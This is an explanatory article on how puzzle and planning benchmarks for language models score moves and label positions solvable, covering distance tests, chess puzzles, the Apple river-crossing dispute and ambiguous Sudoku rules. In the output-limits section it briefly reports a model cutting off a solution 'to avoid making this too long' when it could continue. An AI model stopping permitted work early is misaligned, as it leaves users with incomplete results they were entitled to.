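No move can do better. If s′ were two moves closer than s, then making that move and following the shortest solution from s′ would solve s in fewer than h\*(s) moves, which is impossible. A move that meets the test is always available from a solvable position that isn't already a goal, because the first step of a shortest solution meets it. And a player who always chooses such a move can't go round in circles, since the distance falls every time. (If moves have different costs, h\* is the cost of the cheapest solution, and the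 1 becomes the cost of the move.)

Kokel and colleagues give an example with a ferry that carries one car at a time between two ports, here called A and B. The ferry starts empty at B, where cars 2 and 3 are. Cars 0, 1 and 4 are at A. The goal is to swap cars 0 and 3 and leave the others where they are. Three moves are legal at the start, and the shortest solution takes six moves: load car 3, sail to A, unload it, load car 0, sail to B, unload it.

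| Move | h\* afterwards | Goal still reachable? | Closer to the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load car 3 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Sail to A empty | 6 | yes | no |
| Load car 2 | 7 | yes | no |

The puzzle is still solvable after the ferry sails across empty, because it can fetch car 0 first and car 3 afterwards, but that also takes six moves, so the crossing brings the goal no closer. Loading car 2 is worse because it has to be unloaded again. A solvability check accepts all three moves, while the distance test accepts only the first.

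The drawback is that the checker needs shortest solutions, which are often much harder to find than just any solution. This hardly matters in the 8-puzzle, because a program can work backwards from the solved board and record how many moves away each of the 181,440 solvable positions is. Larger tasks need an optimal planner, a program whose plans are guaranteed to be the shortest possible.

Kokel and colleagues reduce this work for their next-action question by storing, for each position, a list of moves known to bring the goal closer and a list of moves known not to. If a model gives a legal move on neither list, the checker applies it, runs an optimal planner on the old and new positions, and accepts the move if the shortest plan is now exactly one step shorter.

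o1-preview answered 80% of these questions correctly, GPT OSS 120B 78% and GPT-4o 55%. Choosing a legal move at random would be right about 24% of the time, averaged over the domains, though the figure varies from 3% to 49%. In Grippers, which looks like one of the easier domains, all nine models in the breakdown scored between 10% and 30%, against 20% for random choice. There were only ten questions per domain, but when strong and weak models all do so badly on an easy task, it is worth checking the questions.

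o1-preview did far better at choosing a move that shortens the route than at listing the legal moves, even though a program can list the moves almost instantly and finding the shortest route can take exponentially long. The form of the answer probably explains much of this difference, since the first task needs only one good move and the second needs a complete list.

Some of the lower scores may be due to a limit on answer length. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), except for the GPT OSS models, which needed 4,000 because their reasoning ran longer. DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length but had the 1,000-token limit. It scored 36% on next actions, behind DeepSeek V3 with 47%, possibly because it ran out of tokens.

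The distance test can also be too strict. PlanBench counts GPT-4's six-step Blocksworld plan as a success even though four steps were enough, but the distance test would mark at least one of those six steps as wrong. Mannem and colleagues avoid this conflict by separately scoring whether moves are legal, whether the model reaches the goal, and how much longer its route is than the shortest one. They also stop any attempt that takes more than twice the shortest number of moves.

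### Giving models the list of legal moves

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 solvable 8-puzzles to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. The models had no access to code, and at first they had to write a complete solution in one answer. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with a prompt that included worked examples of a search. It reached 68% when given up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle. Each new attempt continued from the last valid position, and the model was given a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution.

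Those 34 solved puzzles took 48.9 moves on average, compared with 21.0 for the shortest solutions. In the 8-puzzle, every move changes the distance to the goal by exactly one, so about 35 of the 49 moves must have reduced it and 14 increased it. More than a quarter of the moves would therefore count as wrong under the distance test, even though every solution succeeded.

Many of the failed attempts ended in an illegal move, so Schepanowski and Ling gave the model a list of the legal moves at each turn, along with the current board and its previous move, and asked for the best move. A program made that move and asked again, up to 50 times. No 8-puzzle needs more than 31 moves, so a player who always moved closer to the solution would have solved all of them.

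None of the four models solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided loops but used up its 50 moves in 68% of attempts. On average, it made nearly 47 legal moves and ended about six steps closer to the goal.

In a sliding-tile puzzle, Manhattan distance adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. It is easy to calculate, but it often underestimates the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle and never overestimates it. A good solution may also have to increase it for a while, for example by moving a correctly placed tile out of the way. It therefore measures progress only roughly and can't show whether a particular move was right.

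Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models have weak planning, even when they no longer have to work out which moves are legal. The models certainly chose badly, but the set-up made mistakes unusually hard to correct. After a move in the wrong direction, sliding the tile back always brings the goal one step closer. But the prompt told the models not to undo the previous move, and returning to an earlier board counted as a loop. So after a mistake, the set-up ruled out one of the moves that the distance test would accept.

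The prompt also left out all the earlier boards. Even without undoing a move, a player can return to an earlier position in 12 moves by moving the gap three times around the same block of four squares, and the prompt would not show the repetition. GPT-5-Thinking had solved some of these puzzles when it could plan the whole route in one answer, so having to start afresh at every move probably contributed to its drop to zero.

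All four models are now old. GPT-6 Astra completed most of Zhang and colleagues' LongPuzzleBench, a different test that also requires many moves in a row. The 2025 result is best read as an example of how legal moves can fail to make progress, not as a limit on what current models can do.

### Positions with a single best move

In a game against an opponent, there is no fixed number of moves to the goal, so a benchmark needs another way to rank moves. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A generator played games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish at a randomly reduced strength. Stockfish at full strength then looked for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The generator threw out easy cases, such as taking an undefended piece. About one game in five produced a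 usable position, and the final set has 100 positions.

All the demanding work happens before the test. The checker then compares the model's move with the stored best move and gives credit only for an exact match. An illegal move, a blunder and a decent second-best move all score zero.

The restriction to one best move also leaves out most ordinary decisions. In the Game of 24, the position (14, 12, 12) would qualify, because only 14 − 12 leads to a solution. The position before it, (5, 9, 12, 12), would not, because it has several good first moves. A benchmark built this way measures whether a model can find the only good move. This is useful to know, but it is a different skill from making steady progress when many moves would work.

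When Epoch AI published the puzzles in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, the highest of 55 results, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 15 right. Models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the humans' puzzles than on the full set, so those puzzles were somewhat harder.

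The "best" move here is the one Stockfish picks. The program examines far more positions than a person could, but it rarely searches to the end of the game, so its choice is a very good estimate but isn't proven to be best. A different version of Stockfish, or a longer search, might sometimes produce another move. Epoch AI kept too few records to establish which version it used. An outside audit in October 2026 approved the benchmark but found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before giving a move. The benchmark's second version, released that month, prompts a model to answer immediately when its token budget runs out. Its scores are broadly similar to the earlier ones but not exactly comparable.

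Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) applies the same method to 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't train for it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each position really has only one best move. Epoch AI marks illegal moves as incorrect and answers with no readable move as unanswered, and neither earns credit.

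## Where solvability labels come from and how they go wrong

Any check that goes beyond the rules of a puzzle depends on labels worked out before the test. A benchmark builder can get a label by searching all the positions, proving a rule that covers them, playing backwards from a solved position, or editing a task whose label is known. Each method can go wrong in its own way, and one such mistake appeared in a widely discussed 2025 paper from Apple.

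### Searching every position

A search ends when it finds a solution, runs out of positions to try, or runs out of time or memory. In the last case, the position's solvability is unknown, but a program with only two labels may record it as "unsolvable". The safe choice is to leave the position out, as Kokel and colleagues did with states whose solvability they could not determine.

A limit on the number of moves can also cause a solver to label a solvable puzzle unsolvable. In a classic riddle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) finds four shortest solutions, each with 11 crossings. A solver limited to ten crossings would label the riddle unsolvable.

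They avoid this by deriving the limit on trips from the puzzle. With four missionaries and four cannibals, there are 13 safe ways to divide the people between the banks. A shortest solution never repeats a position, so it needs at most 13 outward trips. Their program follows every possibility through 14 outward trips without reaching the goal, which proves that the larger puzzle has no solution.

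A search that tries everything can still miss a solution through careless arithmetic. The numbers 3, 3, 8, 8 make 24 in only one way, as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8 ÷ 3 and arrives at about 23.99999999999999, so a solver that tests for exactly 24 will call the puzzle unsolvable. Working with exact fractions fixes this. (A solver limited to whole numbers would miss the solution too, but it would be following a different reading of the rules.)

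One missed solution can also make labels higher in the tree wrong. If the solver overlooks (14 − 12) × 12, it mislabels the position 2, 12 as unsolvable, and then 14, 12, 12 as well, because no other move from 14, 12, 12 works. The position before that, 5, 9, 12, 12, keeps its correct label only because it has other good first moves.

### Using a rule instead of a search

In the 8-puzzle, counting the pairs of tiles that are out of order is enough to label any board. A 2×2 board with three tiles shows why such rules work, and how easily a builder can misapply one. The solved board is on the left, with a dot for the gap:

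```
1 2      2 1      1 .
3 .      3 .      3 2
```

Every slide moves a tile one step around the ring of four squares, and no tile can overtake another. The tiles on the solved board are in the order 1, 2, 3 clockwise from the 1, as they are on every board that can reach it. The order on the middle board is 1, 3, 2, so it is unsolvable. Each order accounts for 12 of the 24 possible boards, so half are unsolvable.

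The board on the right is one slide away from the solution. But its tiles, read row by row, are 1, 3, 2. One pair is out of order, and under the 8-puzzle's rule an odd count means the board is unsolvable. The rule fails here because the board is two squares wide, so each vertical slide moves a tile past one other tile, instead of two as in the 8-puzzle, and switches the count between even and odd.

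When a board has even width and its goal has the gap in the bottom row, a position is solvable if the number of inversions plus the number of rows the gap is above the bottom row is even. The right-hand board has one inversion and its gap is one row up, so the total is 2 and the board is solvable. A builder who used the 8-puzzle's rule on all 24 small boards would mislabel the 12 with the gap in the top row.

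Solvability labels also depend on the goal position. If the solved 2×2 board had the gap first instead of last, with the tiles still in order, every label would flip. The same is true of the 4×4 board, but on the 3×3 board no label would change.

Skipping the test altogether is worse, because a puzzle made by shuffling loose tiles at random is impossible to solve about half the time.

### Playing backwards and editing

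Starting from a solved position and undoing legal moves always gives a solvable position, because the player can retrace the steps. This also gives the builder a solution, though it may not be the shortest. Each step must reverse a legal move, so a Sokoban generator has to pull boxes instead of pushing them.

The drawback is that this method never produces a dead end. Checker Jumping, one of the four puzzles in the Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), shows what it leaves out. Red checkers start on the left and move only right, blue ones start on the right and move only left, and the two colours must swap sides. A checker slides into the gap or jumps over one checker of the other colour. With two of each colour, two careless slides by red end the game:

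```
R R . B B   →   R . R B B   →   . R R B B
```

No checker can move in the last position, and backward play from the goal never reaches it. Backward play produces only solvable positions, so a model could score 100% on a yes-or-no test built entirely this way by always answering "solvable".

Erasing digits from a completed Sudoku is also a form of backward play. The grid always stays solvable, but it may gain a second solution. A checker that compares moves with the stored solution would then reject valid moves that lead to the second one.

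A builder can create dead ends by editing a solvable task. Swapping two tiles in the 8-puzzle always works, because it changes the number of out-of-order pairs from even to odd or from odd to even. Most edits are less reliable. In the Game of 24, changing the 14 in 14, 12, 12 to 13 makes the position unsolvable, but changing it to 10 leaves another solution, (12 − 10) × 12. An edited task therefore needs a new label from a search or a proof, even when the builder only means to make the task larger and assumes it will stay solvable.

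### Checking the labels independently

For a "solvable" label, the plan itself is the certificate, and a plan validator such as VAL can check it automatically. An "unsolvable" label needs a certificate of another kind. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, propose one that describes a set of states. A checker has to confirm three facts about the set:

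- The start state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- No legal move leads out of the set.

If all three conditions hold, the player can never reach the goal. The parity rule has the same form, because the 8-puzzle boards with an odd count form a set that excludes the solved board and that no slide can leave.

For a large task, the set may be too big to list, so the certificate has to describe it compactly, for example with a logical formula. In the original study, *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), the same researchers modified a planner to produce certificates and wrote a separate program to check them. The overhead was tolerable, and the certificates work with a wide range of planning methods.

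A certificate applies only to the task as the programmer encoded it. If that encoding differs from the instructions given to the model, the label can be wrong even though the certificate is valid.

### Why a model's own verdict is not enough

Asking a strong model whether each position is solvable can produce wrong labels, and the model's answer comes with no proof. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, on a solvable puzzle in which five pairs of people must cross a river in a boat that holds three. The model failed to find a solution, and some of its outputs described the task as "logically impossible". Models vary a good deal in how well they recognise unsolvable tasks, but even a skilled model can make this mistake.

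Models have also had trouble with the simpler job of checking a finished answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4 attempt four kinds of puzzle, 100 of each. They then asked GPT-4, in a separate request, whether its answer was right. If it answered no, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they had a correct program such as VAL do the checking and report only whether each answer was right.

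The first three columns of figures give the percentage of puzzles solved. The last two come from a separate test of GPT-4 as a checker. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names disguised.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
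| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Checking its own work made GPT-4 worse in three of the four puzzles. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so it usually threw away a good colouring and went on to a worse one. Its overall accuracy as a checker there was 72.4%, which sounds respectable until one notices that rejecting every answer would have scored 76.4%. (The accuracy printed for Blocksworld, 71.8%, doesn't match the error counts beside it, which give 82.4%.)

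Most of the improvement came from a reliable checker, and feedback added little in most of the puzzles. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the original question up to 25 times and let the checker pick out a correct answer, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 44% of the colouring problems. Feedback helped more in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 scored 87% when told its first error and 72% when the question was only repeated.

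GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would make far fewer of these errors. But if they label the positions, their mistakes may resemble those of the models under test, and the benchmark would then count those mistakes as correct answers. A model can still help by writing a solver or proposing a certificate, provided that a reliable program checks the result.

### River crossings with no solution

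In the Apple paper's River Crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross a river. The boat cannot travel empty, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for four or more. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) gives the smallest boat that works.

| Pairs | Smallest boat that works | Boat in the Apple test | Solvable? |
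|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 6 or more | 4 | 3 | no |

The reason is that when both banks have agents, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. A boat for three has room for only one complete pair, and taking one pair over and bringing one pair back makes no progress, as Spahn and Zeilberger point out for the equivalent missionaries puzzle. The only other option is to move all the agents on one bank in a single trip, which is possible only if that bank has three or fewer.

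Six pairs can get no further than three pairs on each bank, with the boat on the far side. If one pair brings the boat back, the near bank has four agents, but the boat holds only three. If the three agents on the far bank bring it back instead, all six agents are on the near bank again. With five pairs, the same stage leaves only two pairs on the near bank. When one pair returns, there are three pairs there, and their three agents can cross together.

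Efimova proves this for every number of pairs from six up. For the missionaries version, she lists all the positions the group can reach from the start. With N pairs there are 2(N + 3) − 1 of them, or 17 for six pairs. The goal isn't on the list, and no legal trip leads to a position outside it, so the list is a certificate of unsolvability. She also shows that if the missionaries version has no solution, neither does the version with couples, which is the actors-and-agents puzzle under an older name.

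Apple's checker was a program that followed each boat trip to make sure that nobody broke a rule and that everyone reached the far bank. Checking an answer this way can't show that a puzzle has no solution. Running a solver before the test could have shown that this puzzle was unsolvable, since six missionaries, six cannibals and a boat have at most 98 arrangements.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that the Apple test included impossible crossings, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The paper lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author, alongside Alex Lawsen, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. It complains that models received zero for correctly recognising an impossible task, but doesn't show a response in which a model did so. No response to these puzzles could earn a mark, but a bare "impossible" might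 have been left out of the results rather than scored zero, because Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, with a list of moves.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the crossings with fewer than six pairs. They explain that with six or more pairs, the best boat size becomes four, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They don't say that the removed puzzles had no solution. In the version published in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings, they still conclude that accuracy collapses as puzzles grow, and they answer the main criticisms in an appendix.

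Their defence is that most models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two. This is fair, because that puzzle can be solved in 11 trips and the first mistake came as early as the fourth. The zeros for three pairs are therefore evidence about the models, unlike the zeros for six or more.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with solvable crossings only, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each puzzle. The model reliably solved crossings with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, the largest groups that a boat of that size can get across.

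The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that finds a simple pattern doesn't have to search. With a boat for four, the group can take two pairs over, bring one back and repeat, which gets N pairs across in 2N − 3 trips, or 197 for 100 pairs. The retest also used a different model from the Apple study, so it can't show that the models Apple tested would have done as well. It does show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Even Dellibarda Varela and colleagues make a mistake about solvability in their discussion, where they write that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have a "broader solution space", although by their own rule these puzzles have no solutions.

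### The separate dispute over output limits

Opus and Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi results, arguing that the answers were too long for the models' output limits of 64,000 or 100,000 tokens. The puzzle is solvable with any number of discs, but the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N discs, and the models had to write out every move.

The comment's first version assumed that a model writes out the whole sequence again at every step, so that the length grows with the square of the number of moves. At five tokens per move, it put the limit at seven or eight discs, close to where the models began to fail, although its own formula gives six or seven. But the final answer needs each move only once. The corrected version allows ten tokens per move and puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs. It concedes that the models' accuracy collapsed well below that limit, but keeps the objection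 to River Crossing.

The correction matters because an eight-disc solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is a small fraction of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that, with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs from the revised paper.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Output length therefore explains the failures on very tall towers but not those that begin at around eight discs.

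Opus and Lawsen quote a model that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long", which is some evidence that models sometimes stop when they could continue. This could partly explain another Apple finding, that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles. When Opus and Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models did very well. However, there were few trials, and writing a familiar program is a different skill from carrying out its steps.

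The unsolvable crossings don't affect the Apple paper's other results, which don't depend on a wrong solvability label. Models still failed on larger versions of Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and Blocksworld, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped in the first two puzzles. These results are hard to interpret for other reasons, and they describe models from early 2025.

### What wrong labels do to a score

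Suppose that 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with which positions a model finds hard. The 5% is only an assumption for the sake of the calculation. A model earns a mark when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. If its true accuracy is a and the share of wrong labels is e, its expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% wrong labels |
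|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |

If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, the best models' scores fall most, while random guessing scores the same. The gap between a 90% model and a 70% model shrinks from 20 points to 18. A perfect model scores 95%, so a score well above that would suggest that a model shares some of the labeller's mistakes.

o1's scores give a rough check on FineReason's labels. It scored 97.4% on state checking in the Game of 24, so at most about 2.6% of those labels are wrong, unless o1 and the solver made the same errors. Its score of 81.0% on Sudoku is too low to rule out a larger share of wrong labels there.

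A time limit can cause solvable positions to be labelled unsolvable, but not the reverse. If 25 of 250 positions labelled unsolvable have a solution, a perfect model will appear to miss 10% of the dead ends. A model that calls positions unsolvable too readily will look better than it is.

The prompt for FineReason's next-move question also includes the solvability label. If a solvable position is mislabelled "unsolvable", the correct answer is recorded as a step back. A model then scores by trusting the wrong label and gets no credit if it sees the solution and plays towards it.

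When models must produce a full solution and a share u of the tasks has none, a model that solves a fraction a of the solvable tasks scores a(1 − u) overall. If u is 5%, a model that solves 90% of the solvable tasks scores 85.5%. In Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, u was 100%, so a perfect planner would have scored zero, the same as a model that listed boat trips at random.

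## When the move rules can be read in more than one way

A benchmark can label a position's solvability correctly and still score a model's answer unfairly, because the benchmark builder also has to decide which moves to accept. In the Sudoku next-move prompt that Chen and colleagues print, a model can choose among ten correct digits, but the rules can be read as accepting all ten or only one.

### Ten correct digits, and perhaps one right answer

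The prompt uses the same grid as the printed yes-or-no question. Here are its last two rows, with the only possible completion on the right:

```
3 6 . | . 5 . | . 7 2        3 6 4 | 8 5 1 | 9 7 2
. . . | . . 4 | 3 8 .        9 5 1 | 7 2 4 | 3 8 6
```

The prompt labels this grid solvable and records one dead end, a 1 in row 8, column 3. It defines a move as writing a digit from 1 to 9 in an empty cell or erasing a filled one. The grid has ten empty cells and 71 filled ones, so there are 161 moves.

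| Move | Number | Can the player still fill in the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| write a digit that repeats one in its row, column or box | 79 | no |
| write the recorded 1 in row 8, column 3 | 1 | no |
| write a correct digit | 10 | yes |
| erase a digit that the player wrote earlier | 37 | yes |
| erase a digit printed in the original puzzle | 34 | yes |

If a model may fill any cell, writing a 6 at the end of row 9 is correct, because no other digit fits there. But the search that built the tree appears to have filled the cells from left to right and top to bottom. In such a tree, this grid has only two children, with a 1 or a 4 in row 8, column 3. A checker that looks up the answer in the tree would accept the 4 and reject the 6. A player who always writes a correct digit but picks the cell at random would then score 10% on this grid instead of 100%, and about 2% on the starting grid, which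 has 47 empty cells.

Chen and colleagues don't state whether their checker accepts a move in any cell or only in the next cell in the search order, and the instructions published with their code don't settle it. The paper describes the search as capturing "all possible states", which suggests that a move can fill any cell. The printed errors are less help. In two of them, o1 skips the next cell in the search order, but both answers would be wrong under either rule. One puts a second 5 in a box, and the other fills in two correct digits at once. Chen and colleagues fault the repeated 5 and the extra digit without mentioning the skipped cell. If o1 had written just one of its two correct digits, its mark would have depended on the unstated rule.

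Requiring a move in the next cell would also penalise sensible play. Row 8, column 3 is the only empty cell where two digits fit without breaking a rule, so a person would probably start elsewhere. *Sudoku-Bench*, a set of 100 mostly unconventional Sudokus by Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025), lets the model choose the cell. According to the prompt text in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, the next digit may be easy to place on a nearly full board because some cell has only one candidate.

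### Erasing digits and the meaning of "unsolvable"

The Sudoku grid with the recorded 1 in row 8, column 3 is labelled "unsolvable", although the player can erase the 1 and carry on. As in the Game of 24, the label only makes sense if undoing a move doesn't count towards a solution.

This is clear in the yes-or-no prompt, where the question is whether it is possible "to fill the remaining cells". The next-move prompt omits that phrase, includes the labels without defining them, and then lists erasing as a move.

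In a grid puzzle about six jugglers, the correct answer depends on whether the player may change existing entries. An earlier clue has put the juggler from Menlo in sixth place. Under another clue, Melissa performs two places before this juggler, so she would have to be fourth, but Howard already is. The position is therefore a dead end. o1 found the contradiction, moved the Menlo juggler to fifth place and Melissa to third, and answered that the position was solvable. Chen and colleagues class this as inconsistent reasoning. That is fair if existing entries must stay, as the prompt's phrase "current configuration" suggests, but the prompt never states this rule, and o1's answer is correct if the player may take entries back.

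The Sudoku prompt also lets the player erase digits printed in the original puzzle, which can turn a dead end into a finished grid. Keep the wrong 1 in row 8 and erase the printed 4 in row 9. The last two rows now have a completion:

```
3 6 1 | 8 5 4 | 9 7 2
9 5 4 | 7 2 1 | 3 8 6
```

Every row, column and box of the full grid contains the digits 1 to 9, which is all the prompt requires of a valid solution. But it solves a different puzzle, because it has a 1 where the original had a printed 4.

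### New positions that are already lost

Chen and colleagues define a right answer at a solvable position as "an unvisited child", but their list of errors includes moves to unsolvable children. Many children are both unvisited and unsolvable, so the two rules conflict. From 14, 12, 12 in the Game of 24, for example, nine combinations remain besides the recorded 14 + 12, and eight of them lead to dead ends. A checker that followed the definition would accept all nine, while one that followed the list of errors would accept only 14 − 12.

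The printed example of this error is consistent with both readings, because GPT-3.5 repeats the recorded dead end, which is wrong under either rule. Judging by the scores, though, the checker probably does require a move to lead to a solvable position. Half of the Game of 24 positions are solvable, and at those, combining almost any two numbers would satisfy the definition, yet GPT-4o got only 23% of the next-move questions right.

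In the grid puzzles, it can be hard to tell what counts as a move. A move enters "the values indicated by that clue". In the puzzle about a doctor's appointments, Billy has the noon slot and Ambercare insurance. One remaining clue is that the noon patient is either Terry or the person with Ambercare, which adds only that Terry's appointment isn't at noon. But the recorded dead end shows Terry at 10:00 after "applying" the clue, while the other clues put Terry at 9:00. Applying the same clue can therefore produce a wrong entry or a right one, and on a strict reading it indicates no entry at all.

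### Which digit to take back

Suppose the player writes the wrong 1 in row 8, column 3 and then an 8 in the next cell. The 8 is correct, and a search that works from left to right would take these two steps. The grid is now unsolvable, and the model has to take back an entry.

| Answer | Checker that wants the latest move undone | Checker that wants a solvable grid |
|---|---|---|
| erase the 8 | right | wrong |
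| erase the 1 | wrong | right |
| erase the printed 4 in row 9 | wrong | right, unless printed digits must stay |

Both checkers are reasonable, but they grade every answer in the table differently. Undoing the latest move is ordinary backtracking. Erasing the 1 directly removes the cause of the problem and keeps the 8, which the player will need.

Chen and colleagues require a return to the parent, so the answer here would be to erase the 8. That leads back to the grid with only the 1 added, which is also a dead end. The prompt would include this earlier grid, marked "Unsolvable", and an instruction to make a move that progresses towards a solution, yet only going back to that grid would earn credit. Going back two moves, to the last solvable grid, would count as a backtracking failure.

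In both printed examples with an unsolvable grid, the latest digit is the wrong one, so the two checkers agree. They can disagree when the mistake was made earlier. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their 250 unsolvable Sudoku grids contain an earlier mistake, so we can't tell how many of the "backtracking failures" were attempts to remove the real mistake.

Undoing the latest move also requires information that a Sudoku grid doesn't contain. If the player had written the 8 first and the 1 second, the grid would look the same, but the latest move would be the 1 and both checkers would require erasing it. FineReason's prompt supplies this information by showing the two previous grids.

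Seely and colleagues avoid the problem by making every placed digit final. In their step-by-step test, the model must place at least one digit per turn, and the first wrong digit ends the run. The model can still try out and discard ideas while it reasons. Each puzzle has a single solution, so it is always clear which digits are wrong. But this means the test can't measure recovery from a mistake. On the full-size 9×9 puzzles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits before its run ended.

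### Fractions that change the label

Some unstated rules change whether a position is labeled solvable. In the Game of 24, the only solution for 3, 3, 8, 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which passes through the fractions 8/3 and 1/3. If every intermediate result must be a whole number, the first step is illegal and the position is unsolvable. FineReason's printed prompts allow "basic arithmetic operations" and don't mention fractions. A model that assumed whole numbers, as in some versions of the game, would answer "unsolvable". That answer would be correct under the model's rules but would be scored as wrong if the solver used for labeling allowed fractions.

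By contrast, a ban on negative numbers would never make a solvable set of starting numbers unsolvable. It would make some moves illegal, such as 12 − 14, but a player can always reverse the subtraction and adjust the next step. For example, (12 − 14) × (3 − 15) and (14 − 12) × (15 − 3) both make 24. To check whether a vague rule affects the labels, a builder can run the solver under each version of the rule and compare the results.

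### What happens after an illegal move

A benchmark that has a model play many moves in a row also needs a rule for illegal ones. One option is to end the run immediately, and another is to reject the move and let the model try again. The choice makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose that each attempt at a move has a probability p of being illegal, regardless of what came before. If the first illegal attempt ends the run, the chance of getting through n moves is

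(1 − p)ⁿ.

If it takes k illegal attempts in a row to end the run, the chance is

(1 − pᵏ)ⁿ.

If p is 3%, a model has a 54% chance of getting through 20 moves under the strict rule and a 15% chance of getting through 63. If the run ends only after four illegal attempts in a row, both chances are above 99.9%. Scores under the strict rule mainly measure how rarely a model makes an illegal move, and the rule's effect grows with the length of the task. With retries, occasional illegal moves rarely end a run, so the score depends more on whether the model can find a way to the goal.

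Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use the strict rule when their agents act step by step. An action that the rules forbid ends the run, on the grounds that in a real system it might be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. But if a command names an object that doesn't exist or leaves out an argument, the agent gets an error message and can continue, because the system can refuse it without harm.

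Illegal actions ended 66% to 68% of the runs on solvable tasks, depending on the type of agent. GPT-4o solved at most 40% of these tasks step by step, but 77.5% when it wrote out the whole plan in advance. An illegal action also made a written plan fail, so the rule wasn't stricter for agents. But an agent could have learned from a rejection and tried something else, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting illegal actions instead of ending the run would have favoured agents. They leave open whether the agents would have recovered. On unsolvable tasks, about nine in ten of the agents' failures ended with an illegal action, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would later have noticed that the goal was out of reach.

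Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, have models play Chinese chess against a strong program from 119 positions where the model's side can force checkmate. The system rejects illegal moves, and a model loses if it makes more than three in a row. In one setting, the model sees the board only at the start and must keep track of the pieces from the list of moves. The models lost an average of 27.6% of their games through invalid or missing moves in this setting, compared with 2.7% when they saw the board and the legal moves at every turn.

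This rule measures recovery separately from strength. Four models (Qwen 3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) recovered from at least 88% of their rejected actions, while Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% when they couldn't see the board. Despite its high recovery rate, Opus 4.7 won at most 0.8% of its games without a view of the board. The low recovery rates also show a flaw in the formula with k, which treats each new attempt as a fresh chance. A model that has lost track of the board may keep making illegal moves until it forfeits.

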